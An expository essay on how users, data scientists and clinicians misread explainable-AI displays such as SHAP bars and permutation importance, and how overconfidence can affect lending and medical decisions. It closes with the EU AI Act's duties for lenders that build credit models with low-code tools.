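Permutation importance is the drop in a model's performance when the software shuffles the values in one column. Shuffling income gives each applicant a randomly chosen person's income but leaves their payment record unchanged. Suppose the toy model classified every applicant correctly before the shuffle. Income matters only for the half of applicants who have missed no payments, and the shuffle changes the income level of half of those people, so the model is wrong about a quarter of all applicants. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, and income gets a bar of 25 points. Missed payments get an equal bar for the same reason.

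This chart doesn't show whether a higher value in a column raises or lowers the chance of approval. A model that approved only people with low incomes and clean records would produce identical bars. If two columns contain nearly the same information, both can look unimportant, because the model can still use one when the software shuffles the other.

A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes as one input changes. To plot income, the software sets everyone's income to the same value, leaves their other columns unchanged, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values. In the toy model, the average is 0 when everyone has a low income and 0.5 when everyone has a high one, so the line rises by 0.5. But a high income adds 1 to the output for people with no missed payments and nothing for everyone else, so no individual's output rises by 0.5.

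SHAP explains a single prediction. It takes the difference between this applicant's output and the average output, and divides it among the inputs with a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which was designed to split a team's winnings among its players. Imagine learning the facts about an applicant one at a time and updating the expected output after each. An input's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order. In symbols, the value for input i is

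φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the average output when only those inputs are known. The second bracket is the change from learning i after the inputs in S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. (An exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one, and 0! counts as 1.)

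Two inputs can be considered in only two orders. For an applicant who meets both conditions, the expected output starts at 0.25, rises to 0.5 once one condition is known to be met, and reaches 1 once both are.

| Order | Change from high income | Change from no missed payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Payments first | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+0.375** | **+0.375** |

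The starting value and the two contributions add up to the output (0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1). Eight inputs have 40,320 possible orders, so software usually estimates the contributions or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. If the inputs are correlated, v(S) can be defined in more than one way, and the choice affects the bars.

### Why subtracting a bar gives the wrong answer

A SHAP bar shows a feature's share of the credit for an output, but a loan officer can misread it as the effect of changing that feature. If she sees +0.375 next to "high income" for an approved applicant, she may subtract it from the output of 1 and get 0.625. Because the cut-off is 0.5, she concludes that the model would have approved him without a high income. In fact, the output would have been 0, because the model requires both a high income and a clean payment record. SHAP calculated the bar correctly,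 but most of income's contribution here depends on the clean payment record.

The same mistake can mislead someone who has been refused. An applicant with a high income and a missed payment gets an output of 0, with Shapley values of +0.125 for income and −0.375 for the missed payment. Removing the negative bar gives 0.375, so the officer might wrongly tell him that a clean record would not have been enough, when the model would then have output 1. His income also gets a positive bar, although the model would have refused him with a low income too.

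Subtracting a bar works better for the officer's scoring formula from earlier, which has no interactions between inputs. Even there, she needs to know what the bar compares the applicant with. If past borrowers missed half a payment on average, his two missed payments get a SHAP bar of 0.8 × 1.5 = +1.2. Subtracting that bar from the formula's total gives the score he would have with an average record, whereas a clean record would lower the total by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. With a forest or a neural network, interactions can make the subtraction fail altogether, and the chart may look no different. An officer who learned to read SHAP on a simple model could do the same subtraction on a complex one and get no warning that it no longer works.

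### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* shows how readily people read more into an explanation than it contains, though it did not test for this subtraction. Xuan, Small and colleagues recruited 200 people in Britain, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. Like the participants in the other experiments below, they had not built the model. The model, either a decision tree or a logistic regression, used health measurements to predict whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease.

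Each person saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different patient and disease. They then judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of the statements.

| Explanation | Correct when the explanation could settle it | Typical unsupported conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Map of how the output changes with two inputs | 85% | These two inputs matter most |
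| Bar chart of each input's importance | 68% | Raising an important input raises the risk |
| Counterfactual: a change that would alter the output | 53% | The inputs it mentions matter most |
| The whole model, as a diagram or formula | 50% | The input at the top of the tree matters most |

"Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average. They did best with the counterfactual explanation, where 39% recognized that it wasn't enough to judge the statement. For the other three explanations, only about 20% to 27% did, based on the coefficients in the study's statistical model. With these three, most participants thought they had learned something the explanation did not contain, rather than simply being unsure, since random guessing among the three answers would have given 33%.

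When the explanation could settle a statement, people who judged it correctly were more confident than people who got it wrong. When it couldn't, the people who got it wrong were more confident, and this difference was statistically clear for the importance chart and the whole model. Average confidence was only slightly lower for the statements the explanation couldn't settle, at 67 out of 100 compared with 72 for the others. An officer's confidence may therefore help her when she compares the lengths of two bars, but mislead her when she assumes that a long bar counts against the applicant.

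General skill with charts did not prevent misreading. People who scored higher on a graph-reading test did slightly worse on the statements that could be judged true or false from the explanations. Participants were also worse at recognizing the limits of explanations for the decision tree than for the logistic regression, though the difference was barely significant. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a model that seems easy to understand leads to more misreading.

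Some of these errors may have come from what users already believed rather than from the chart. One statement was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes, which many people would believe without any explanation. They would be wrong about what the chart showed, but they wouldn't have got the idea from it. The importance bars were calculated from the formula's weights or the tree's splits, not with permutation importance or SHAP. A user could hardly tell this from the picture, since all of these methods can produce the same sort of ranked bar chart.

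### Data scientists misread them too

Training may not protect users from misreading these displays. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalized additive model, which resembles the officer's scoring formula but gives each input a curve instead of a fixed weight, so a chart can show exactly what the model does with that input.

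The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, 38, to imitate a common way of filling in blank cells. The model's predictions therefore spiked at age 38. Only four of the 11 participants raised any doubt about this. Another wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Low-code tools also fill in blank cells, so the credit officer could see a similar spike in a plot of her own data.

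On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six common problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were popular, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". A lender who pays a well-known vendor could easily think the same.

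A survey then tested whether 197 people with machine learning experience, all of whom had received a tutorial, knew what the charts measured. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two charts. About half did not understand the scores at all and often mistook them for the model's predictions or the true outcomes.

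The researchers showed about half of the survey participants charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they found the explanations about as reasonable and rated the model about as ready for use. One of them looked at a rearranged chart and explained that a married, college-educated person in full-time work would naturally have a high income. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready to deploy.

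People who felt they understood the charts still tended to do better on four multiple-choice questions about reading them, with a correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. People with more machine learning experience also read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But a person can pick out the third-longest bar without knowing what its length measures. If understanding a chart includes knowing that, the high ratings of understanding are harder to justify.

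### Stopping at a good-enough answer

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment to find out why trained people misuse these tools. The 119 participants, who had used machine learning for more than three years on average, answered five multiple-choice questions about a similar table of incomes and a model trained on it. One group worked in an ordinary programming notebook and had to produce any explanations themselves, with optional hints. The others received ready-made charts or an interactive dashboard.

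| | Correct answers | Minutes | Mental effort (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ready-made explanations | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| Charts of an additive model | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The researchers explain these results with bounded rationality, the theory that people make decisions with limited time, information and attention. People often satisfice, meaning they accept the first option that seems good enough instead of comparing them all. One question showed how each input had contributed to a prediction and asked what the model had predicted. The right answer required weighing all the contributions. A tempting wrong answer relied on one large negative bar, which was only the model's starting value.

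Another of their examples is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Changing one 37-year-old passenger's age to 70 doesn't flip the prediction from "survived" to "died", because the passenger was traveling first class. A reader might expect it to flip, since charts of the whole model show that older passengers were less likely to survive. As in the toy loan model, the effect of one input depends on another, so plausible reasoning about a single input gives the wrong answer.

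Kaur and colleagues had expected the interactive dashboards to make people think harder and do better. People reported more effort than with the static charts, but their answers were no more accurate. Some complained about the number of colors, words and buttons. The researchers conclude that people stopped early with the static charts because everything seemed clear, and fell back on guesses with the dashboards because finding anything was tiring. People with prior machine learning experience were no less likely to settle for what seemed good enough.

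The theory fits these results, but it would also fit many others, since almost any hasty mistake can count as satisficing. The comparison group also had some explanations. Its members used about three hints each, some of which led to charts, so the experiment partly compared people who had to work for an explanation with people who received one at once. The hints alone can't explain the difference, because dashboard users opened just as many and still did worse, so the extra 15 minutes may have mattered more.

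Higher accuracy went with lower confidence in this experiment (a correlation of −0.25). This seems to contradict the 2020 survey, but the survey asked people how well they understood the charts, while the experiment asked how sure they were of their answers. The group without ready-made explanations was both more accurate and more cautious, which could by itself produce much of the negative correlation.

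These results suggest that a chart can lead people to stop investigating a model early, and the credit officer's tool gives her few other ways to continue. The results don't suggest that she would be better off with no charts, because the comparison group could write code to investigate the model and she can't.

### Better understanding, less trust

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) gives vendors a good reason not to judge an explanation display by whether customers trust their models more after seeing it. The study's 818 participants, mostly beginners or people with no knowledge of machine learning, looked at loan decisions by a model biased against women. In a test, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

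The researchers first compared six displays, showing each to a different group with the same seven loan scenarios. Participants said what the model had decided, which input mattered most and which inputs had pushed the decision each way. They scored highest with LIME (41.2 points on average) and the two SHAP charts (39.7 and 38.7). They scored much lower (23.9) with plots showing how the output for one applicant would change with a single input. A partial dependence plot is the average of many such plots.

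People who saw the poorly understood plots trusted the model most, with an average trust score of 58.3, compared with 45.8 for one of the SHAP charts. Across all six groups, people who understood their display better tended to trust the model less. The statistical analysis linked this mainly to their being more likely to see that the model was unfair. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.33).

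Follow-up experiments changed one thing at a time. Adding printed values to the plots improved comprehension, made people notice more bias and lowered their trust. Using a fairer model raised trust, as it should. But Kaufman and colleagues also raised trust slightly by adding plots to a display of the biased model, which made the bias less noticeable, so a display that people trust more may be hiding a fault.

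The comprehension questions were easier to answer with SHAP and LIME, because those displays show each input's contribution directly. But none of the questions covered what would happen if an input changed. In the toy model, a plot of the approved applicant's output against his income would fall from 1 to 0, which would correct the officer who expected 0.625. SHAP would have encouraged her mistake, even though people found it easier to read than this kind of plot.

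Written explanations can also make a system look more capable than it is. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), Sieker, Junker and colleagues studied a system that answers questions about pictures, and sometimes gave it grayscale images so that it lacked information about color. Explanations generally made people rate the system as more competent, whether or not it performed well, although the researchers had expected them to help people notice the limitation. These ratings reflect belief in the system's abilities, which is closer to confidence in its predictions than to a sense of understanding it.

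### When displays do help

Several experiments have found that explanations can improve understanding. In Hase and Bansal's study, LIME helped students predict a model's outputs for a table of personal records. Xuan and colleagues describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on a university admissions algorithm, in which people understood the algorithm better when they could see its workings or interact with it. Seeing its workings did not make them feel they understood it better, which is the opposite of an explanation gap. Xuan and colleagues also describe an experiment in which showing people several counterfactual examples improved both their understanding and their satisfaction.

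Kaufman's experiment with printed values is the most direct evidence about what makes a display work, since nothing else about the plots changed. Displays also work better when they answer the user's question. Xuan's participants were right 85% of the time about how two inputs changed an output when they had a map showing this, but few recognized that the same map couldn't rank all seven inputs.

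Matching the chart to the structure of the model also seems to help. In the 2020 survey, people read the charts of the additive model more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less effort. An additive model has a separate curve for each input, so plotting those curves leaves out no interactions, whereas SHAP compresses any interactions into one bar per input. The two groups also saw different models, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy and effort.

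Users do better when they investigate a chart. One participant in that survey had only two months' experience with machine learning, but worried about the spike for people in their late thirties, because they would get older and the model didn't account for that. Another had four years' experience and was shown a scrambled chart, but saw no "red flags".

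## What unfounded confidence does to high-risk decisions

A credit officer may misread the charts that explain her model, but if the model makes fewer mistakes than she would, her applicants could still be better off when she follows it. Anyone who claims that a false feeling of understanding does harm has to answer this objection.

### Trusting a model without explaining it

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends this kind of trust in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. This is reasonable because studies show that the drugs help. Doctors have also relied on plausible theories about the body to choose treatments that later turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that where causal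 knowledge is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, evidence that a model is accurate can matter more than an explanation of how it works. If hospitals insisted on explainable models and these were less accurate, patients would be worse off.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that hospitals or courts usually have to choose between an accurate model and one they can explain. She argues that when the data are a table with meaningful columns, a simple model is often about as accurate as a complex one. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It comes with a questionnaire of more than 100 questions, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offenses predicted new arrests about as well. A clerk may never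 notice a mistyped answer in a long questionnaire, but a wrong number of past offenses is easy to spot in a short rule.

Rudin also objects to adding a separate explanation to a complex model. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are.

Much of this disagreement is about how much using a simpler model reduces accuracy, which depends on the task. Nobody can write a short list of rules about the thousands of pixels in a medical scan, but for a lender's table with eight columns, the loss may be small or zero. If a random forest scores 89% on the officer's 200 test rows and a decision tree scores 85%, the difference is eight applicants, which could easily be due to chance.

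London's argument also justifies less trust than a low-code user may place in a model. The evidence for a drug typically comes from trials that compare patients who took it with patients who did not. The officer's 87% comes from one random sample of her own past loans, and nobody has compared the decisions she makes with the model to those she would make without it.

Doctors who prescribe lithium also know that they don't fully understand it. They test their patients' blood regularly, because a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. An officer who wrongly thinks she understands her model sees less reason to test its decisions regularly. She expects to recognize a bad refusal, since she believes she knows which factors the model uses. Her mistake about the model can therefore do harm even if London is right, because it may lead her to skip the testing that his argument depends on.

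Rudin's argument also has a practical limit, because an interpretable model prevents harm only if someone inspects it and recognizes what is wrong. People are sometimes less likely to notice a model's large errors when they can see its weights. Rudin acknowledges that a good interpretable model can take considerable effort and expertise to build, which low-code users tend to lack.

### When test accuracy is a poor reason for trust

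A test on held-out rows estimates how often the model would be right about more cases from the same table. Its accuracy on next month's applicants, which is what the officer wants to know, can be very different.

The table may contain information that nobody has at the time of the decision, a fault known as leakage. Detjen's team planted such a column in its stroke data. A lender's table might include the number of reminder letters sent to each borrower, which stays at zero until a borrower falls behind. A model could use it to reach 98% accuracy in the test, because the test rows include that number too. New applicants have received no letters, so the model might approve nearly all of them. The main warning sign in the results is suspiciously high accuracy, but an officer who takes a high score as proof of a good model will welcome it.

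The test rows may also represent some groups poorly. Suppose 20 of the officer's 200 test rows are borrowers who had been in their jobs for less than a year, and the model misclassifies ten of them. If it misclassifies 16 of the other 180, its overall accuracy is still 87%, although it is right for only half of the newly employed.

Conditions can change after the test. Suppose the model recognizes 60% of the applicants who would default and 94% of those who would repay. If one in five applicants would default, the model's accuracy is about 87%, and about 10% of the loans it approves go bad. If a recession raises that share to 40%, accuracy falls to 80% and 22% of the approved loans go bad, even though the model recognizes each kind of applicant as well as before.

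Explanations would help with only some of these problems. A chart that ranks "reminder letters" as the most important input would expose the leak to anyone who knows when the lender sends them. But the officer needs accuracy figures for separate groups to find the problem with newly employed applicants, and she has to keep comparing predictions with repayments to notice the effect of the recession. Feeling that she understands the model could discourage her from doing any of this.

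### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case in which test accuracy hid a dangerous flaw. In the 1990s, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network predicted deaths most accurately. But another model, trained on the same records and made of readable rules, included the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

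Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In the records, however, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients, because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that followed the rule that asthma lowers risk would have sent these patients home, without the care that had kept them alive. The researchers chose not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and they could not see what else it had learned.

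A larger test set would not have revealed the flaw. The held-out patients with asthma had also received intensive care and most had survived, so the test results would have confirmed the rule. The model was good at predicting who would die under the existing care, but the hospitals needed to know who would be safe without that care.

By London's reasoning, the mistake was using a model for a decision nobody had tested it for, and that seems correct. A trial of that decision could have exposed the flaw, but only by sending patients with asthma home and seeing what happened to them. A doctor could find the flaw in a list of rules in a few seconds, without putting anyone at risk. The case therefore supports Rudin's view, at least where experts can read the model.

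Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on pneumonia records, with a few extra charts for pairs of inputs. It was about as accurate as the more complex models they tried. It also gave patients with asthma a lower risk, but the doctors could see this in the chart and remove or correct that part of the model.

Now suppose a hospital administrator with no training in machine learning uploads the same records to an AutoML tool. She sees a high accuracy score and a chart of column importance with a visible bar for asthma. The chart doesn't show whether asthma raises or lowers the predicted risk. She knows that asthma is dangerous for these patients, so the bar will probably make her more confident that the model has learned something sensible. If the chart had shown the direction of the effect, the same knowledge could have helped her spot the flaw.

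A SHAP chart for a patient with asthma would show asthma lowering the predicted risk of death, but the user would have to open that chart and notice the bar's direction. She could also explain it away, as some data scientists in Kaur's study did with strange patterns in their charts, by supposing that people with asthma see a doctor sooner. She would not notice the problem from individual predictions either, because most pneumonia patients survive and "low risk" is an ordinary result. If she did find the problem and deleted the asthma column, the software could still pick up much of the same pattern from a column of inhaler prescriptions.

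The same thing could happen at a lender whose staff phone every borrower with a poor payment record a week before each payment is due. If most of these borrowers then pay on time, a model trained on their loans could rate a poor payment record as harmless. If the lender stopped phoning because of this rating, more of these borrowers would probably default.

### From overconfidence to a wrong decision

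Many organizations have a person review a model's outputs before acting on them. If the reviewer overestimates how well she understands the model, she may check fewer cases closely, accept more of the model's errors, and give the people affected the wrong reasons for decisions.

In an invented example, a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A careful reviewer catches 40 of the errors and an overconfident reviewer catches 15, so 25 more people receive a wrong decision with the overconfident reviewer. A gap of this kind is plausible. In Buçinca's experiment on meals, when the AI was wrong, people were 15 points less accurate with the explanation they trusted more.

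This arithmetic leaves out the correct outputs that reviewers overturn. Suppose the careful reviewer also overturns 5% of the 900 correct outputs, and the overconfident one only 1%.

| | Careful reviewer | Overconfident reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model errors caught, out of 100 | 40 | 15 |
| Model errors let through | 60 | 85 |
| Correct outputs overturned, out of 900 | 45 | 9 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 105 | 94 |

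The careful reviewer now does worse than the overconfident one, and also worse than the model with no reviewer, which would make 100 wrong decisions. To improve on that, she has to overturn fewer than 40 of the model's correct outputs, or about 4.4%. Lowering a reviewer's confidence is therefore not enough, because she also has to know which outputs to doubt. An accurate understanding of the model could help her do so.

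The total also counts all errors equally, though reviewers learn about some much more easily than others. If the officer accepts a wrong approval, she finds out when the borrower stops paying, but if she accepts a wrong refusal, the applicant never gets the loan and nobody learns that he would have repaid it. Her refusals will all look correct even if some were wrong, and her confidence in them may keep growing.

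The refused applicant may be the only person in a position to object, but he needs the true reason to do so. In the earlier example, the decision tree refused a man for his missed payments and high monthly debts. If the officer sincerely but wrongly tells him that he hasn't been in his job long enough, he may wait two years, apply again with the same debts, and be refused again. If he knew the real reasons, he might pay off one of his debts. He might also recognize that one of the missed payments was his bank's mistake, but the false explanation gives him no reason to check his record.

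### What explanations did to clinicians' judgment

Three experiments in health care are relevant to parts of this path. In all three, clinicians used a finished system, or a mock-up of one, that they had not built themselves.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a neural network that estimates whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five invented patients, participants saw three explanations: a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule. They then rated whether each explanation had increased their understanding of the model and their trust in its predictions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

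| Average agreement | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize feature attributions. Clinicians' ratings show that they liked these best, but the study did not test whether they understood them. An attribution can seem clear and still mislead, as the subtraction mistake with SHAP bars shows. Participants also had no wrong prediction to catch, because the model rated all five patients as high risk and a clinician on the research team had confirmed that they appeared to be.

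The study did find that explanations changed how clinicians thought about the patients. Participants ranked the five facts that best indicated a patient was in danger, and could revise the ranking after each explanation. They re-ranked an average of 0.68 facts each time. Brown and colleagues regard this influence as a useful second opinion, and with a sound model it could be. With the pneumonia model, it might lead a nurse to worry less about a patient's asthma. A clinician who adopts the model's reasons also becomes less able to notice when they are wrong.

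Most participants preferred short explanations. Thirty of the 39 wanted to see only the few most important inputs, and 32 of 38 wanted only the main conditions of a rule. This preference is understandable on a busy ward, but a short list would leave out an odd input with a modest effect.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) fits less well with the idea that confidence leads to fewer checks. In the study, 121 US clinicians who treat patients remotely diagnosed strep throat from a photograph of the throat and a list of symptoms. They first judged four cases with the Centor score, a standard checklist, and then four more with a simulated AI. The AI came with its accuracy figures, bars showing how much signs such as pus and redness contributed to its result, or photographs of similar cases.

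| | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with bars | AI with similar cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strep cases identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Perceived understanding (1 to 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

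Clinicians agreed with the AI more than with the checklist but did not trust it more. When they saw the accuracy figures or the bars, they trusted the AI significantly less than the checklist and sent significantly more healthy patients for a test. With similar cases, neither difference was significant. The bars are the most relevant display because they look like the ones in low-code tools. Clinicians who saw them felt they understood the AI about as well as the checklist, yet they ordered the most tests, so a feeling of understanding does not always lead people to check less.

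The experiment can't show whether explanations make people accept errors, because the AI was right every time. The extra tests were therefore unnecessary here, though they would have protected patients if the AI had been wrong. The large gain in accuracy also calls for some caution, because the AI's output was "positive" or "negative", whereas the checklist put the chance of strep at only 11% to 17% for patients who had it. A clinician who trusted that figure would have answered "negative".

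Gomez and colleagues attribute the clinicians' low trust to unfamiliarity with the system, whereas clinicians know the Centor score well and professional bodies endorse it. A low-code user, by contrast, chose the tool, supplied the data and may use the model every day. She may therefore be less cautious about her own model than these clinicians were about a system built by strangers.

### More explanation, more confidence in wrong outputs

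In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) showed six radiologists 36 images of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, with a model's rating of each from 1 (benign) to 5 (malignant). The model is normally right about 93% of the time, but the researchers chose cases where half of its ratings were wrong so they could see whether the radiologists accepted the errors.

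For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's rating. For another 12, they also saw scores for visible features, such as how round the nodule was and how sharp its edge was. For the last 12, they saw example images of each feature as well. For every nodule, they then gave their own rating and stated their confidence in the model's output. Their rating counted as correct if it was within one point of the true one.

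The radiologists did better with more explanation when the model was right. When it was wrong, they did worse with the fullest explanation than with none, and seeing only the scores made little difference. More explanation tended to raise their confidence in the model's wrong outputs but had little effect on their confidence in its correct ones.

Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, as Gallée and colleagues acknowledge. Each display also came with its own set of nodules, so some of the difference could be due to harder images. The radiologists worked from a single flat slice with no patient history, and said they normally examine nodules in three dimensions. Having less information may have made them readier than usual to accept the model's output. But Gallée and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues with the same pattern, in which explanations improved people's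 answers when the system was right and made them worse when it was wrong.

Participants liked that the explanations used the same criteria radiologists learn in training. Five of the six agreed that the feature scores had helped them judge the nodules. An explanation in an expert's own vocabulary is easier to follow, but it can also make a wrong answer sound like a colleague's judgment. A display that lists income, debts and missed payments could mislead a lender in the same way.

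Explanations do not always change people's reliance on a system. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports two user studies of predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime. The type of explanation, including none, had no effect on appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. In the first study, however, people said they trusted the system more with a hybrid explanation than with any other kind. One interpretation in the paper is that users felt they understood the system whatever they saw, which would fit the high ratings Chromik's participants gave before seeing any explanation.

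### When the person affected accepts the explanation

People can appeal wrong decisions, which provides another check on the model and its reviewer. ResponseSource's 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

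On a seven-point scale, participants' belief that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional confidence in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

The researchers present this as good news for courts, and it partly is. They found that explanations built trust mainly by making people feel respected, and someone who loses a case fairly is better off knowing why than paying for a hopeless appeal. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, had similarly found that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, but less so when the AI's decisions are easier to interpret.

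But the reported figures don't distinguish between correct and incorrect rulings. An explanation that discouraged only hopeless appeals would be useful, but one that discouraged justified appeals just as much would leave more errors uncorrected, and the court would see only fewer appeals. A reviewer who sincerely believes a false explanation could give a loan applicant the same reassurance. Participants also only imagined a ruling, and people who have lost money or custody of a child may be harder to reassure.

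The press release is probably about *Explanation matters*, a 2025 workshop paper listed in the Trinity College Dublin staff profile *Professor Brian Barry*. The paper's title matches the release's subject, the effect of explanations on trust and perceived fairness in AI-assisted judging, but Barry's name and the paper's title don't appear in the release.

### How far the evidence reaches low-code users

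Some steps of the path have more support than others. Clinicians reported that explanations increased their understanding and trust, and people imagining a court case trusted the process more and were less inclined to appeal. The study of radiologists provides some direct evidence that people accept more errors when a model's output comes with an explanation. The step from overconfidence to fewer checks has the least support, since the strep-throat experiment found more testing. None of these studies recorded the reasons a reviewer gave the person affected or followed the same people from a false feeling of understanding to a harmful decision.

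Hardly any of this evidence comes from people who built a model with a low-code tool. The closest finding is that most NovaClass users said they would deploy their classifiers, but they were answering a hypothetical question, not deciding anyone's loan or diagnosis. Low-code users could be more careful when a decision is real, but they could also be less careful than the clinicians, who had years of training in the decisions they were making and were shown a system they had not built.

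None of the studies described here documents harm to anyone from a low-code model, and the pneumonia researchers found the flaw in their model before any hospital acted on it. This is weak evidence of safety, because researchers seldom study how AI-assisted decisions affect people. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of the effects on individuals whose cases were sorted, advised on or decided with AI. Harm from a small lender's model would be even harder to trace, because a refused applicant doesn't know which tool the lender used, and the loan officer may unknowingly give him the wrong reason for the refusal.

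## What the law requires people to be able to explain

A lender that gives a refused applicant the wrong reason may be breaking the law, even if its credit officer believes that reason. In the European Union, the lender has duties under the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever method they use to decide.

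### Who is responsible for a low-code model

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and divides most of the duties for these systems between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. A lender that buys a finished scoring system is normally only a deployer. But if a lender's own officer builds a loan model with a low-code tool and the lender uses it to assess applicants, the lender is probably both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

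This case fits the Act poorly because the Act relies on a knowledgeable provider informing a less knowledgeable deployer. Here the lender would be both, so it would have to write instructions for itself. The officer knows the loan table, and the vendor knows the software but has probably never looked at this model.

The vendor still has some duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its tools must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. This doesn't apply to tools available to anyone under a free and open-source license, such as SHAP. If a lender replaces a vendor's explanation service with SHAP, as Google and AWS suggest, SHAP's developers don't have to agree to give it this help.

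If the lender instead used a vendor's general customer-scoring system for loans, the vendor would have to share technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

### What the AI Act asks of the lender

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | After the 2026 amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | Provider | A system whose output deployers can interpret, with instructions that cover its accuracy and limits | Same text, postponed |
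| 14 | Provider | A system that people can oversee: they can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it | Same text, postponed |
| 26 | Deployer | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and notice to the people the system is used on | Same text, postponed |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Not in the postponed sections |
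| 4 | Both | Measures to support employees' AI literacy | Rewritten, in force |

The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. Those duties will now apply to credit models from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. According to the preamble, they were postponed because of delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

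A lender that starts using its model before the deadline may avoid these duties for longer, because under the preamble, systems already in service can continue without additional obligations until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the officer's model on a new year of loans would count as such a change.

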